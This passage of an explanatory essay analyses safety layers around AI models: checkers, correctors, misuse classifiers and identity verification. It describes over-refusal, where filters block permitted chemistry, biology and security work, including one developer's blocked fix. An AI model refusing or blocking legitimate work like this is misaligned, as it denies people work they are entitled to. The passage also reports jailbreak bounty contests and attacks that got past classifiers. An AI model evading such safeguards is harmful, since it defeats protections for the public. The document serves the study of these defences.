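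These figures assume that the checkers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one bad draft in ten looks right to every checker, and that each checker independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each checker still misses 20% of bad drafts, so testing them one at a time would show no difference from the independent case. But three checkers together miss 10.1% of bad drafts instead of 0.8%, and about 2.9% of delivered answers are bad, twelve times as many as with independent checkers. Adding more checkers barely helps, because the miss rate can't go below 10%.

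Correlated false alarms can lower a system's upper-bound capability. If all the checkers reject an unusual style of solution, regeneration will keep producing conventional solutions, and users will never see the unusual ones, even if they are the best the model can produce. Watts and Sokol's theorem shows that, with suitable thresholds and ever more checkers, the system ends up delivering only the answer that checkers approve most often. The system is then safe if that answer is safe, but that answer may not be the best one.

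Language-model checkers probably share mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined reviews in which a critic wrongly endorsed another model's answer. In 85% to 100% of them, the critic had accepted the answer's framing of the problem and checked the work against that framing rather than the problem itself. Several checkers that read the same persuasive mistake may well all accept it.

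Watts and Sokol tried their method on two narrow tasks. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. When six checkers reviewed each draft and at least four had to approve it, 15.6% of delivered answers were wrong, and the cost was 6.6 times the original. In the second, an older model acting as a customer-service bot leaked a password in 22% of its replies to a tricky message. The checkers cut this to 3.2%, and only one of the 137 drafts they rejected was acceptable.

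They also estimated the cost of reducing the failure rate on the password task to one in a trillion. An estimate that treats all bad drafts alike puts it at 41 times the cost of an unchecked reply. An estimate that gives each sampled draft its own approval rate, which allows for some bad drafts getting past most checkers, puts it at 160 times. Neither figure is very reliable, since both extrapolate from 50 sampled drafts. A single rare leak that every checker approves would invalidate either estimate, and a sample that small would probably not contain it.

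### Training a small model to correct a large one

A corrector is meant to keep most of the draft, whereas regeneration discards all of it. Developers can train a separate model as the corrector. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an early example, the Self-Corrector of Welleck and colleagues. It was trained on pairs of flawed and improved drafts, and it also worked on drafts from a larger model than the one that produced its training drafts.

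*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this to helpfulness and safety. Its corrector has 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters. It reads the user's question and the larger "upstream" model's answer, then writes a new answer. It doesn't need the upstream model's weights, so it can be added to a commercial model.

For training data, Ji and colleagues collected answers from open models and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them according to written principles. Answers that already met the principles were left unchanged. This produced about 50,000 triples of a question *x*, an original answer *y*ₒ and a corrected answer *y*꜀. Training adjusts the corrector μ to minimise the average of −log μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*), which makes the corrected answer as probable as possible given the question and the original answer.

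Before this, the corrector went through a warm-up stage in which the "corrected" answer was the original, so it first learned to copy. It then had to learn only how good answers differ from bad ones, which is easier than learning to answer questions. The warm-up improved the final results. Ji and colleagues also think that learning to copy makes the corrector cautious with unfamiliar material. This copying is a learned form of transparency, though nothing guarantees that the corrector will copy when it should.

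The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter corrector on five upstream models. Each helpfulness and harmlessness cell gives scores from two test sets.

| Upstream model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9, +38.2 | +47.0, +70.7 | +11.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +19.9, −5.7 | +7.4, +22.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +20.1, +15.5 | +10.3, +28.6 | +1.7 |
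| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2, −6.6 | +2.4, +4.1 | +9.1 |
| GPT-4 | +18.6, +16.3 | +25.8, +28.0 | −1.2 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are the percentage of comparisons that the corrected answer won against the original, minus the percentage it lost. A score of +16 could mean that the corrector improved 16 answers in every 100 and harmed none, or that it improved 50 and harmed 34. In the second case, the harmed answers could include some of the best ones.

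Within the Llama2 family, the largest model gained least from this corrector, but the pattern isn't consistent. The smaller 2B corrector raised the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat by 17.8 and 21.3, more than the 7B corrector did, and GPT-4 gained more than Llama2-70B-Chat on both measures. Ji and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's gain to its single-sentence refusals, to which the corrector added information and warnings. The average length of GPT-4's answers rose by about 60%. These additions may well improve a response to a risky question, but they have little to do with how well the system does difficult work.

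Tests of coding, general knowledge and maths come closer to measuring upper-bound capability. No upstream model scored lower on these with the 2B or 7B corrector, but the strong models hardly gained. The 7B corrector improved Alpaca-7B's maths score by 9.4% and GPT-4's by 0.1%, which suggests that it mostly copied GPT-4's answers. Every size of corrector slightly lowered GPT-4's truthfulness, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

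*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji et al., 2025) corrects an answer sentence by sentence as it is written. The upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector copies it if it is good or rewrites it if it isn't, and the upstream model continues from the result. This demands less of the corrector than rewriting a complete answer. In a maths problem, for example, the corrector may only have to fix one wrong step, after which the stronger upstream model can finish the solution.

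On fairly easy competition maths, an 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 11.3 points, and a 2B corrector raised it by 6.1. The much stronger Llama3-70B-Instruct gained 3.5 points from an 8B corrector. A 70B corrector did hardly better, adding 3.6 points after 15 rounds of correction, so its gain seems to have been limited less by the corrector's size than by how much was left to correct.

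The safety results are less consistent. Lou and colleagues' main claim is that Llama2-70B-chat gains 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, again measured as wins minus losses, but those figures come from stopping the corrections at one specific round. At most of the earlier rounds the harmlessness score was negative, as low as −32.7, and at later rounds helpfulness dropped below 10% because the answers had become too wordy. Anyone deploying the method would have to choose the stopping point in advance.

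### Does a weaker corrector drag down a stronger model?

The upstream models in those experiments are old and weak by current standards. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard programming problems. One model wrote a program. The other read it, without being able to run it, and submitted either the original or a corrected version.

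| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Fixed by review | Broken by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 106 (91.4%) | | |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 83 (71.6%) | | |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 was weaker than Claude at these programming problems, and its reviews made Claude's work worse. Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's work, but the pair still solved slightly fewer problems than Claude did alone, at about twice the cost.

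Simple algebra explains much of this. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *d* the share of right drafts that it breaks. Review helps if it fixes more drafts than it breaks, which means *er* > (1 − *e*)*d*, or equivalently *e* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failures and broke 13 of its 106 working programs, so *r* is 30% and *d* is about 12%. At those rates, review helps only if more than 29% of the drafts are wrong, and only 8.6% of Claude's were.

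A corrector that helps one model can therefore harm a better successor, even if the corrector works as well as before, because there are fewer errors to fix and more good answers to break. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own failures but only 30% of Claude's, though ten failures are too few to be sure. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the weaker models fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger one. The paper proposes that strong models make "deeper" errors that resist correction.

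*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) reports the largest test of the question, with 48 pairs drawn from 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks covered maths, knowledge, code and reasoning. When the weaker model in a pair reviewed the stronger one's answers, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average. It fell significantly in 22 of the 48 pairs and rose significantly in 8. The largest loss was 12 points, when a 3B model reviewed an 8B model's code. Review lowered accuracy in 10 of the 13 pairs whose models were at least 14 points apart in accuracy.

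In those unequal pairs, on questions that only the stronger model could answer alone, its right answer survived the weaker model's review 87% of the time, about the same as in closer pairs. But such questions made up 30% of the total in unequal pairs and 14% in closer ones, so the share of all questions on which review lost the stronger model's right answer was about twice as large.

The reviewers also tended to follow the answer they were reviewing, even when they could have done better alone. One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 alone, but when it reviewed Llama's answer, it copied the incomplete list and answered 10. On questions that only the reviewer could solve alone, the final answer was right 40%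 of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one.

Zhang and Shrestha got better results by letting both models answer separately and having a small classifier choose between the answers. This was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, and it wasn't significantly worse for any pair of models. It cost 1.9 times as much as the stronger model, while review by the weaker model cost 2.6 times as much. But the classifier needed training examples with known answers. Simply choosing the more confident model's answer did 3.7 points worse than the stronger model alone.

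Selection would also help in the programming case. Suppose the layer kept both Claude's draft and GPT-5.5's revision, ran them against good tests, and delivered whichever passed. It could then solve up to 109 of the 116 problems instead of 96, because it would keep the three fixes and discard the 13 breakages. The same weak reviewer would then slightly raise the ceiling, because the layer would accept its changes only when they passed the tests.

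A layer could instead send only doubtful answers to the corrector, which raises *e*. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that this can fail too. The task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative about a particular person or organisation. The 216 predictions in which the first model had least confidence included 90 errors, a much higher rate than usual. But replacing them with a second model's predictions corrected 24 errors and introduced 59 new ones. At those rates, about 64% of the flagged predictions would have had to be wrong for replacement to break even, and only 42% were.

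*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. In this work, a weak model only comments on a strong model's answer, and the strong model rewrites it. The weak model doesn't have to produce a better answer itself, and pointing out a missing condition may be enough. Jin and colleagues measured how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is close to what the ceiling means here.

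| Test | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With weak critic, 8 attempts | With weak critic, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 83.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | 86.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because each attempt with a critic uses the strong model twice. There, the critic still helped on two of the tests but not on the maths. Some of the gain may come from revising at all, rather than from the critique. On IFEval, Jin and colleagues gave the strong model critiques that had previously turned a right answer wrong, where they could find any, and it still reached 88.0% over 16 attempts. They did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique. Still, none of the three tests shows a weak critic lowering the strong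 model's best result at the same number of attempts, a much better record than weak reviewers have when they write the final answer.

### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

The simplest corrector is the model itself. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models asked to find and fix errors in their own reasoning, without outside feedback, tended to make their answers worse. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) cites two later studies that confirm the basic finding, and compares models with people who revise their own work. On tasks with a right answer, the models' revisions behaved like fresh attempts. If a revision is an independent attempt, then over a whole set of questions it should spoil about as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones, and there is no reason to trust the later version over the earlier one. GPT-5.5 did better when it reviewed its own programs, but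 Claude's three fixes and three breakages are consistent with this pattern.

Newer models still have this problem. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) tested several existing self-correction methods on puzzles and maths, using models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that the methods often turned right answers wrong. The paper's own method, which starts by distilling the task instead of criticising the output, kept right answers intact and improved results overall.

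Reported gains can also overstate how much a layer repairs. A grader may mark an answer wrong because it can't find the final result in the text, and a second pass may simply state that result more clearly. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated such changes in format from changes in content. Content improved only slightly, and format accounted for nearly all of the difference between better and worse results. Making a hidden answer readable is useful, but a simple program can often do it without the risk of damaging the reasoning.

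*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) reports larger gains from a more elaborate procedure. The model writes eight solutions, criticises and rewrites each one four times, and then takes a majority vote. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 29.4% with a vote alone to 58.0% with the full procedure, and the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 79.0% to 81.6%. The smaller model still scored 55.6% when it rewrote its solutions without criticising them, so the criticism explains little of its improvement. The full procedure also takes about 104 model calls per question, compared with 8 for a plain vote.

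Reasoning models correct some of their errors before delivering an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes backtracking after an obvious contradiction from treating a step as doubtful before any error is visible. The second behaviour was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. The easy errors may therefore be gone before an answer reaches an outer layer, which again favours leaving the answer alone unless the layer has information that the model lacked.

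### When is checking easier than producing?

A layer can have such information when checking takes less skill than answering. One counterexample refutes a general claim, for instance, and someone who couldn't have found a proof may still spot a false step in it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) measured this gap with GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on other critiques and answers agreed with the judge's in 95.3% of cases. Agreement can be high partly because many cases are easy, so the figure doesn't show that a weak model can catch subtle errors.

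Breaking a task into steps can make checking easier still. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It gets the whole solution right about once in a thousand tries. If a reliable checker inspects each step and allows up to ten attempts at it, the model succeeds about 99% of the time, averaging about two attempts per step. The layer raises what the system can achieve without writing any steps itself. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind, for a checker that has to learn from examples.

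Other checks require redoing the task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics whose verdicts were right had worked out the problem themselves in 95% to 100% of reviews. A checker too weak to do that can usually only guess or accept the answer it is given. A checker may also detect an error without being able to correct it, so it often makes sense for the layer to report the fault and leave the rewriting to the stronger model.

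A single task can include both kinds of check. In the shop's customer database, a program can compare the records before and after a merge equally well however skilled the assistant is. Deciding whether "J. Smith" and "John Smyth" are the same customer is much harder, and a checker needs the same skill for that as the assistant does. A layer that enforces the record count and leaves the matching alone can protect the accountants' records without making the matches worse. Letting a weaker model overrule the matches would probably make them worse.

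## What do filters against misuse cost legitimate users?

Filters against misuse mostly block or replace answers, because editing the answer to a dangerous request rarely makes the answer safe. How much they hinder legitimate users depends on how well they distinguish dangerous requests from similar harmless ones.

### How a misuse classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Building the filters starts with a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't. The chemical-weapons version, for example, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry.

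A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for every category on the list. Automated steps translate and rephrase these examples so that the classifier learns to recognise content rather than particular wording. The developers train the classifier on the results and on ordinary harmless conversations. If the rules change, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

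Including examples from the list of allowed content made the classifiers over 40% more robust to attacks, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about everything else.

The finished system has two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and keeps updating a score for how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

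### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

A developer can change how many mistakes a classifier makes by moving its threshold, which trades one kind of mistake for the other, or by building a better classifier, which can reduce both. The table uses invented figures for a service that receives 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Weaker classifier: harmful missed | Weaker classifier: harmless flagged | Better classifier: harmful missed | Better classifier: harmless flagged |
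|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Middle | 5 | 198 | 2 | 40 |
| Low | 1 | 990 | 1 | 99 |

With the weaker classifier, lowering the threshold from middle to low stops four more harmful requests but blocks 792 more harmless ones. Switching to the better classifier at the middle threshold stops three more harmful requests and blocks 158 fewer harmless ones.

So we can infer little about what legitimate users lost if we know only that a developer made a filter "stricter." Those users lost something if the developer only moved the threshold, but they may have gained if the classifier also improved.

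### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues set their prototype classifier's thresholds to put safety first, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the filtered model to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 people made serious attempts over more than 3,000 hours, and no submission contained answers to all ten in even half the detail an unfiltered model would give. One seemed to, but a software fault had kept sending text for a moment after the classifier flagged it.

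A filter that refuses 44% of traffic is unusable. An improved classifier, built for the same purpose, refused only about 1.74% and let through fewer of the attacks collected from the contest. The attackers hadn't designed those attacks for the new classifier, so its advantage might shrink against attackers with time to study it. Still, refusals fell by a factor of 25 with no measured loss of protection, which no change of threshold could have achieved.

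Another version, limited to chemical weapons, refused over 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The 0.38-point increase is a rough estimate because it amounts to only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

The classifiers blocked people interested in chemistry much more often. In a set of 1,000 real chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4% that the model would otherwise have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals on ordinary traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 26% of those in the much harder GPQA. The virology example earlier showed the same pattern, with a small average loss that fell mostly on experts. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers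 generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so at least part of the problem was that the classifiers weren't good enough at chemistry.

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced the burden further. The researchers began with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, since an answer can look innocent without the question. This was safer but used more compute. They then added a classifier that uses less compute to screen requests first. This first classifier can be overcautious, because a request it flags only goes to the second check.

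In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. It still belongs to the outer layer because it doesn't change the model's weights, but running it requires access to the model's internals.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Traffic refused |
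|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but the 0.073% they measured for the previous generation is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The new classifiers also use over 96% less computation than the old ones. If the old classifiers added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new ones would add less than 1%.

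A "serious breach" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight dangerous questions. Testers found only one in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four. If breaches occur at random, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence that the final system is safer. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the contest had found one against the version in the third row, with considerable effort and automated tools.

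Methods for getting past a filter can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another, both of a kind that had worked on the previous generation.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why an imperfect filter might still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a dangerous project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A novice with full answers from an unfiltered model has a 95% chance of completing each step, so the chance of completing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With the filter, the novice gets full answers to 60% of the questions and half-detailed answers to the rest. A half-detailed answer gives only a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 is about two in a million. Sharma and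 colleagues assume that every step is independent and that the novice can't recover from a failure by asking again, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

Nothing comparable protects legitimate experts, who may need only one answer. The overall refusal rate of 0.05% doesn't measure how often the filter blocks them. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

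### Is there a free lunch?

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) propose in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to let less harm through must make a system less useful or less pleasant to use. They tested the idea on more than twenty filters, including one sold by their employer, Enkrypt AI. That filter did well, and it received the only perfect score on a set of long attack prompts that they had compiled themselves.

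The table shows part of their results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms. PHTest is a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Checker | Score on attacks (WildJailbreak) | Score on harmless lookalikes (PHTest) | Average delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 0.819 | 0.975 | 1.04 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.909 | 0.962 | 1.47 s |
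| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.608 | 0.896 | 0.28 s |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.07 s |

Giving GPT-4o more detailed instructions works much like lowering the threshold for flagging. The model did better on all five sets of attacks and slightly worse on both sets of harmless lookalikes. Azure's perfect score on PHTest is weak evidence of accuracy, because a checker that hardly ever flags anything would get the same result.

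But GPT-4o with short instructions beat OpenAI's moderation service on every set of attacks and on both sets of lookalikes. If every prompt in PHTest really is harmless, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 5% of them and the moderation service about 19%. GPT-4o also added nearly four times the delay. Kumar and colleagues count delay as a drawback, so this comparison doesn't refute their hypothesis, but it doesn't follow that more safety has to mean more blocked users. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which reports results from the BELLS benchmark, also found that specialised products on the market underperformed.

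Tests such as PHTest and OR-Bench measure "over-refusal", the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Developers use them to compare products and to choose thresholds. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, allowed their chemical-weapons classifiers to add up to 5 percentage points of false positives on OR-Bench.

These tests are good at detecting a checker that blocks harmless requests because they contain alarming words. They are less informative about experts' questions, which may contain no alarming words but come close to a forbidden subject. They also count every refusal equally, whether the user wanted a joke or the answer to a research problem. A checker could therefore score very well on PHTest and still reduce the best result a chemist can get.

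### Looking for misuse afterwards

A false positive does less harm if it doesn't block a user's answer. When Anthropic first deployed its weapons classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it combined real-time blocking with offline classifiers that examine conversations later. Offline checks can take longer and use larger models, and a mistaken flag takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user.

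In a method that Anthropic described in October 2026, the model assesses conversations itself. It reportedly flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review, but it would be far too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that the latest classifiers refuse. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both miss.

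Self-assessment doesn't correct the output, because the user already has the answer. It can lead to a banned account or a better classifier, which may prevent the next case. That helps against someone who needs many answers over several weeks, but not someone who needs only one.

A model that judges its own answers is also only partly an external check. The review is a separate step and may catch things the model missed while answering. But the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict, so a gap in the model's knowledge is likely to affect both. If the model itself were the adversary, its verdict would provide very little protection.

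### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely benign. This "safety margin" is meant to ensure that an attack that gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only material that isn't very dangerous. The company made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

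A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that blocking it would prevent, and *B* the benefit of answering it if it is harmless. Blocking is better on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is a thousand times as large as *B*, the developer should block anything more than about 0.1% likely to be harmful. Near that cutoff, even a classifier that estimated every probability perfectly would block up to a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one.

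The result depends heavily on *H*, which includes only the harm that blocking prevents. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, *H* is close to zero and there is little reason to block. Anthropic applies this reasoning when it says that Fable 5 should be allowed to find software vulnerabilities that many widely available models can find, but not those that only it can find.

Filters against misuse can catch ordinary work. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported way around its safeguards. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Outside cybersecurity, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once sent a user to a weaker model. Anthropic later fixed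 that error, and better classifiers should remove many similar ones.

### When the same answer serves both users

Better classifiers can't solve the problem of dual-use tasks, because understanding a request perfectly doesn't reveal who is making it. An administrator and an intruder might ask for the same record-wiping script in the same words. A classifier that reads only the text has to give both requests the same score, so any threshold either blocks both or allows both.

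The missing information here is about the person, whereas in the chemistry mistakes the text often contained the information the classifier needed but failed to use.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. It doesn't mean to block benign uses, such as debugging, though the safety margin catches some of them. The two groups in between are high-risk and low-risk dual uses. High-risk ones include penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic expects to block these on Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it knows are legitimate, and says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It allows many low-risk requests but blocks "a large fraction" of them.

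Weapons research raises the same difficulty. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier Anthropic developed with the US government caught 94.8% of nuclear-weapons queries in tests, with no false positives. The article also notes that a nuclear researcher can be hard to tell from someone who wants to build a bomb. Real requests don't come with the labels that identify harmful prompts in a test.

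Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, advises developers to state clearly that they are defending their own project, because this makes a block less likely. But an intruder can make the same claim, so giving it much weight would make a classifier easier to fool.

### Asking users who they are

Verified-access programmes are meant to supply the missing information. Under Anthropic's three-tier *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approved security professionals can use the company's most capable models with fewer blocks.

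| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations | None set |

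Individuals must show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their security work, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic generally keeps the data of everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse.

Applicants also have to secure their accounts, for instance by replacing their access keys at least every seven days. This makes sense because verification establishes only who applied. Someone who steals an approved user's key gets that user's access, including the less restrictive classifier settings.

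Verification creates a separate group of users among whom harmful requests are much rarer, and applies a more lenient policy to that group. In terms of the earlier table, it leaves the classifier and everyone else's threshold unchanged. A verified penetration tester can then get answers that an unverified user can't, without weakening protection against misuse by unverified users.

Some people think the terms are too demanding. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a complaint by a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. The agent found one problem with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objects to handing over his passport, waiting several days and giving up exemptions from data retention to get permission to protect his own service. He finished the job with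 GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, which confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

This is one person's account, and he doesn't say which Claude model he used. But Cornelißen reports that the post collected over 500 points on Hacker News, and points out that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns. In October 2026, Anthropic also listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the tasks anyone could do without joining the programme. If the developer's account is accurate, the layer blocked work that the written policy allowed, which is a loss of capability on the permitted-tasks reading.

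Anthropic has answered some of the objections. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that a separate company, Persona, holds the ID documents, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but keeps no copies. The target for Defense Access is now two days. Data retention is harder to fix, because Anthropic relies on it to detect misuse by approved users. It is a particular worry in security work, where conversations may describe weaknesses that a company hasn't yet repaired. Some organisations are already exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control.

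techtipsy also argues that the filters don't stop criminals, who simply use models without safeguards. Cornelißen makes a similar point and cites the FBI. In the calculation above, this is a claim that *H* is small. It is convincing for tasks that unfiltered models do well, including, apparently, the one that this developer needed. It is much weaker for tasks that only the strongest models can do, since an attacker who switches to another model then loses the ability as well.

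Approval doesn't remove every block either. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals for permitted work, and every tier excludes some activities, such as the mass destruction of data. Other people with legitimate work can't get the access they need. An independent researcher who develops exploits can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover that work. Companies can't yet apply to use the programme for security tools they want to sell if customers can prompt those tools directly. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because of the risk that they will pass the capabilities on. Users who can't get access are limited to what the ordinary classifiers allow.

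## What happened when one model was released with and without strict safeguards?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cybersecurity organisations with some of those safeguards lifted. The two products share the same weights, so any difference in their scores on the same test must come from the safeguards, the way the test was run, or chance. Although the release wasn't arranged for research, it is a kind of natural experiment that isolates the effect of the safeguards fairly well.

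### What happened to a flagged request

Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal. The company's own apps switched models automatically and notified the user. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

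Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and didn't yet have a precise biology classifier, so it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. By its count, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

That average hides a large loss for biologists. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. A biologist who asked Fable 5 for a hypothesis would usually have got one from an Opus model. The request was legitimate and the weights could have produced a better answer, so this is a loss of capability on the permitted-tasks reading. In its defence, Anthropic says a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. Compared with no release, biologists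 were no worse off and most other users gained a stronger model.

### Five months of changes

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | It replaces a hidden safeguard on AI development with a visible fallback |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |
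| 7 August | A new biology classifier goes into use |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It later found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The safeguards had therefore let through something they were set to block, but attackers could have got it elsewhere. Users still lost the model for almost three weeks, so a failure in external safeguards can also reduce the capability available to users if the response is to withdraw the model.

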